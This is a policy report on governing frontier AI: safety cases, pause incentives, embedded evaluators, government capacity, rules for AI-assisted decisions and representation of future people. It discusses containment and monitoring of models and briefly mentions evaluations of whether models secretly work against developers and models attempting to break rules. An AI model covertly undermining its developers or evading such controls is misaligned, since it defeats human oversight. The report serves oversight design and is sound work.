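### Triggers and safety cases

A trigger set in advance needs a condition that people can check and someone responsible for acting when that condition is met. Such a trigger might have stopped OpenAI's hacking test after the alert in June. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient.

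A company can write a trigger in weeks but may need months of engineering before it can act on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security OpenAI introduced in August caused significant costs and delays. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until staff moved it to safer systems.

Choosing the condition is also hard. In November, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model passes a set level of capability. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more capable by giving it longer to reason,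 without triggering the requirement.

A safety case reverses the burden of proof. Under a trigger, work continues until something goes wrong, whereas under a safety case it waits until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The steps, as described by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, are roughly these:

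1. The team planning a training run documents how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. A different person writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
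5. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff begin pausing every affected run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published seven weeks later, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage. A basic version is therefore quick to set up. OpenAI calls the full version "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

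*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to the long use of safety cases in other safety-critical industries. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But writing them can become a paperwork exercise. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. OpenAI's safety case in September also rested on a false assumption.

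The dissent and the vetoes should make such assumptions easier to catch, and if an assumption is written down, staff at least know which runs to stop when it proves false. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi supports the guidelines but would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, because the current veto holders all work at one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even if it failed.

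### When competitors do not stop

A company that keeps a commitment to pause training may lose business to a rival that never made one. In a hypothetical example, two companies would each lose 100 units in a disaster. Each company that keeps training adds two percentage points to the chance of disaster, which raises the expected loss of each company by 2 units. A company that pauses alone avoids adding those 2 units to its own expected loss, but it loses 3 units of business to the other.

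| | B pauses | B keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +1 |
| **A keeps training** | A +1, B −5 | A −4, B −4 |

Both companies would rather pause together than train together. But each does better by training, regardless of what the other does, so both train and each ends up with a payoff of −4. A legal penalty of just over 1 unit for training would make pausing the better choice whatever the other company does. The penalty can be much smaller than the damage from a disaster, as long as regulators can detect the training.

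If pausing alone cost less than 2 units of business, each company would pause without a law. This may be why voluntary pauses have so far been short. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Gupta notes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much.

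In September, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory testing, independent assessment and checks before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body can agree on definitions within a year or two, but its members can still leave.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would let government agencies or licensed testers block unsafe models. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, and compared this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

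If a company takes 120 days to build each model with the previous one's help, it produces about three a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days between models would reduce this to about two, while the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try voluntarily would reduce it only to 2.7. The rule matters more as AI speeds up the work. If building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would still limit companies to four generations a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, because companies could keep using older models while they waited.

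Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* consider Amodei's proposal far too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei replies that a full stop is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build such systems first. President Trump cites the rivalry with China to argue for lighter rules, while Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment so that American companies have enough of a lead to be careful. A national speed limit therefore depends either on those controls working or on an international agreement, which would probably take much longer than a national law.

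### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Regulators cannot enforce a pause if they don't know what companies are training. One remedy is to embed outside evaluators in each company, with much the same access as its staff. Amodei proposed this in September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how well a company monitors the models it uses internally.

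Anthropic and OpenAI had both started by mid-November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

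OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. The table draws on NDTV, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
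| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, and restricted contact with staff |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
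| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's version falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. None of its four projects checks whether the company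 follows its own safety commitments, which would have been the most useful thing to check in July.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Bank supervision has a mixed record. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks. Another objection, from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, is that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Six people can still find serious problems in the areas they examine, but a lack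 of findings about the rest of the laboratory isn't evidence that it is safe.

Evaluators also have a reason to be lenient if the company chooses them. Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, The Decoder reports. There is good evidence for assignment from pollution auditing. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, some factories received randomly assigned auditors instead of hiring their own. These auditors were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. They reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Setting up such a system for AI would probably take a year or two, and the small number of qualified evaluators would make it hard to keep them independent of the companies.

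Signatories of the White House accord agreed to have an external auditor and a board committee responsible for AI risk. The accord has no legal force, but an Illinois law will make audits mandatory from 2028. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. A board committee can be set up in months, but its members usually depend on managers for information. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024, and it did not prevent the summer's incidents. Committees would probably work better if evaluators reported to them directly.

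### Government capacity

The legal power to block dangerous models is useless if no official can recognise one. The usual remedy is a technical institute inside government. Britain set one up quickly, announcing a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) by November. But the institute relied on companies to share their models voluntarily, and governments cannot match what those companies pay. An institute can offer researchers unusual access and a chance to serve the public, though it will probably lose some of its best staff to the companies it examines.

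Forethought also suggested that governments that adopt AI too slowly prepare emergency teams of outside experts. A government would recruit specialists from universities, non-profits and companies, arrange their contracts and security clearances in advance, and have them practise together once or twice a year. In a crisis they would join the responsible department within days. Governments could set this up in about a year, but not during a crisis, because clearances alone can take months.

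The rescue of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, is an encouraging precedent. The site barely worked when it opened in October 2013, but a small group of engineers, many from technology companies, helped get it working for most users within about two months. Their task was easier than judging an AI system, because everyone could see whether the website worked.

Such a team also needs several experts in each specialty, because some will be unavailable when they are needed. If each specialist has a 40% chance of being free in a given week, the chance that at least one computer forensics expert is free is 78% with three on the list and 95% with six. The experts who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and may expect to return there after serving on the team. Governments can bar them from decisions about their own employers,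 but with so few companies in the field, this could exclude the only people who understand the system in question.

Governments may still fail to act, because of a shutdown, political deadlock or sheer speed. A few backstops would work without a decision from the centre:

- A licensing law can make inaction safe. If a training run needs approval, a regulator that is too overwhelmed to answer leaves the run on hold. If the law treats silence as approval, the run goes ahead. The safer default is costly when the regulator is merely slow, so companies would need a right to appeal to a court.
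- State governments can act when the federal government does not. California has sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed.
- Courts can award damages even if no regulator noticed the problem. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would stay liable when they had followed the rules. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which may be far less than the harm from a catastrophe.

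### Rules for officials who use AI advice

An institution can change how its own staff use AI without waiting for a law. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer policymakers five principles:

- **Control:** decide what the model is for, choose it deliberately, and keep the ability to do the work without it.
- **Rigour:** check its output against original sources.
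- **Accountability:** name a person who answers for each decision it contributed to.
- **Fairness:** look for groups and views that it has under-represented, and find other sources on them.
- **Transparency:** disclose its use, in more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it only corrected the grammar.

A department could adopt these five in a month, but nobody has tested whether they improve decisions. An official could sincerely claim to follow all of them while accepting bad advice. More specific procedures would make that easier to detect.

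Staff could record their own answer before they see the AI's. Suppose a team does this for 400 decisions and changes its answer in 60 after reading the advice. If reviewers later judge that 40 changes were improvements and 20 were mistakes, the advice has helped overall, and the team can look for what the 20 mistakes had in common. Recording answers first makes most sense for consequential decisions.

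An office could also consult a second model, but this gives limited protection against errors. Two models from different companies might each err on 8% of questions with two possible answers. If their errors correlate at 0.42, as Hossain and colleagues found for frontier models, the second model would repeat about 47% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if the errors were independent. Disagreement between the models is still a useful reason to examine a question more closely.

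Saved prompts would let an inquiry find out what an official asked and whether the wording steered the answer. Outsiders have seen almost none of the prompts written by German or British ministers. Officials who expect their prompts to be published may use AI on their own phones instead. Departments could make this less likely by providing a good approved tool and releasing prompts only after a delay, as many governments do with cabinet papers.

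Colorado's unemployment office learned from a control group that its AI tool added little. An office can keep a permanent control group by handling a random tenth of its cases without AI. With 2,000 cases a month, it would usually detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7% within five months. It would also have a comparison ready whenever the supplier changed the model, which addresses the complaint that new models arrive before trial results do. If the tool were clearly better, this would be unfair to the people in the control group, and the office should then reduce the group or end it.

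Decisions about fast-moving technology can also be set to expire unless renewed. Expiry forces a review, but the review may be a formality. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 provisions due to expire in the Patriot Act, the US surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks. Good rules can also lapse because of deadlock. Reviews would be more meaningful if officials recorded, when they made a rule, what evidence would justify ending it.

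These procedures would be stronger if courts checked for them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from an old problem in American law. Agencies need expertise that judges, legislators and the public can't easily check. The law has therefore made agencies keep records and give reasons, but this paperwork has itself become hard to follow. Changing one number in an air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

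Caputo thinks AI could help overseers question records of this size, and proposes three rules for agencies that use it. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system used in a decision, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. The agency would also go through a new legal process when an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, for example by rejecting benefit claims that the old version approved. Courts, which once deferred to agencies because of their expertise, would instead defer to those that had properly audited their AI.

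One difficulty is that an audit measures how a system performs across many cases, while a court has to decide one. If a system is right for only 60% of a group that makes up 5% of claimants, but for 97% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still about 95%. Caputo wants audits to cover fairness as well as accuracy, which would help if the auditors thought to examine that group separately. Claimants would still need a way to challenge individual decisions. Caputo expects his proposal to reduce the total burden, because one audit can serve many decisions. Agencies could start the dossiers now, but a new standard of deference would need courts or Congress to accept it and could take many years. The case for the proposal so far rests on legal history and argument.

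### Giving weight to future people

All of these designs leave elected governments with the same incentives, including a strong one to favour current voters over people who aren't born yet. That matters for AI because some decisions may be hard to reverse. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose four remedies:

1. Research institutes and archivists inside government would study long-term effects and preserve what officials learn.
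2. Posterity impact assessments would estimate how major laws affect future generations.
3. Futures assemblies of ordinary citizens would deliberate on behalf of future people.
4. A separate legislative house would represent future generations.

The first two could begin within a few years. Assemblies could also start as advisers in that time, perhaps with AI tools to help them deliberate, but giving them real power would take longer. A new legislative house would usually need constitutional change, so it would probably take a decade or more.

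Weaker versions already exist in Finland, whose parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and in Wales, which passed a law in 2015 creating a commissioner for future generations. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 but did not renew it after its first term, which suggests that a body with no voters behind it is easy to abolish, especially once it delays something the government wants.

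A deeper objection is that nobody knows what future people will want, so the people representing them may promote their own views instead. But most future people will presumably want to be alive, free and able to correct their ancestors' mistakes. Representatives with a mandate only to protect those things would have less room to impose their own preferences than a house that could vote on everything. But these reforms would still arrive too late for the first major decisions if AI research is automated by 2028.

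The times below are rough estimates for a government or company that starts now and has political support.

| Design | Within two years | Probably a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers and safety cases | Rules within one company; perhaps a national law | Rigour comparable to nuclear power; binding international limits |
| Outside scrutiny | Embedded evaluators, board committees, first mandatory audits | A large, independent auditing profession |
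| Government capacity | Technical institute, emergency team, default rules | Expertise throughout the civil service |
| Rules for AI advice | CRAFT principles, recorded judgements, saved prompts, control groups, expiry dates, dossiers | Settled court doctrine on auditing AI |
| Weight for future people | Research institutes, impact assessments, advisory assemblies | Assemblies with binding powers, a legislative house |
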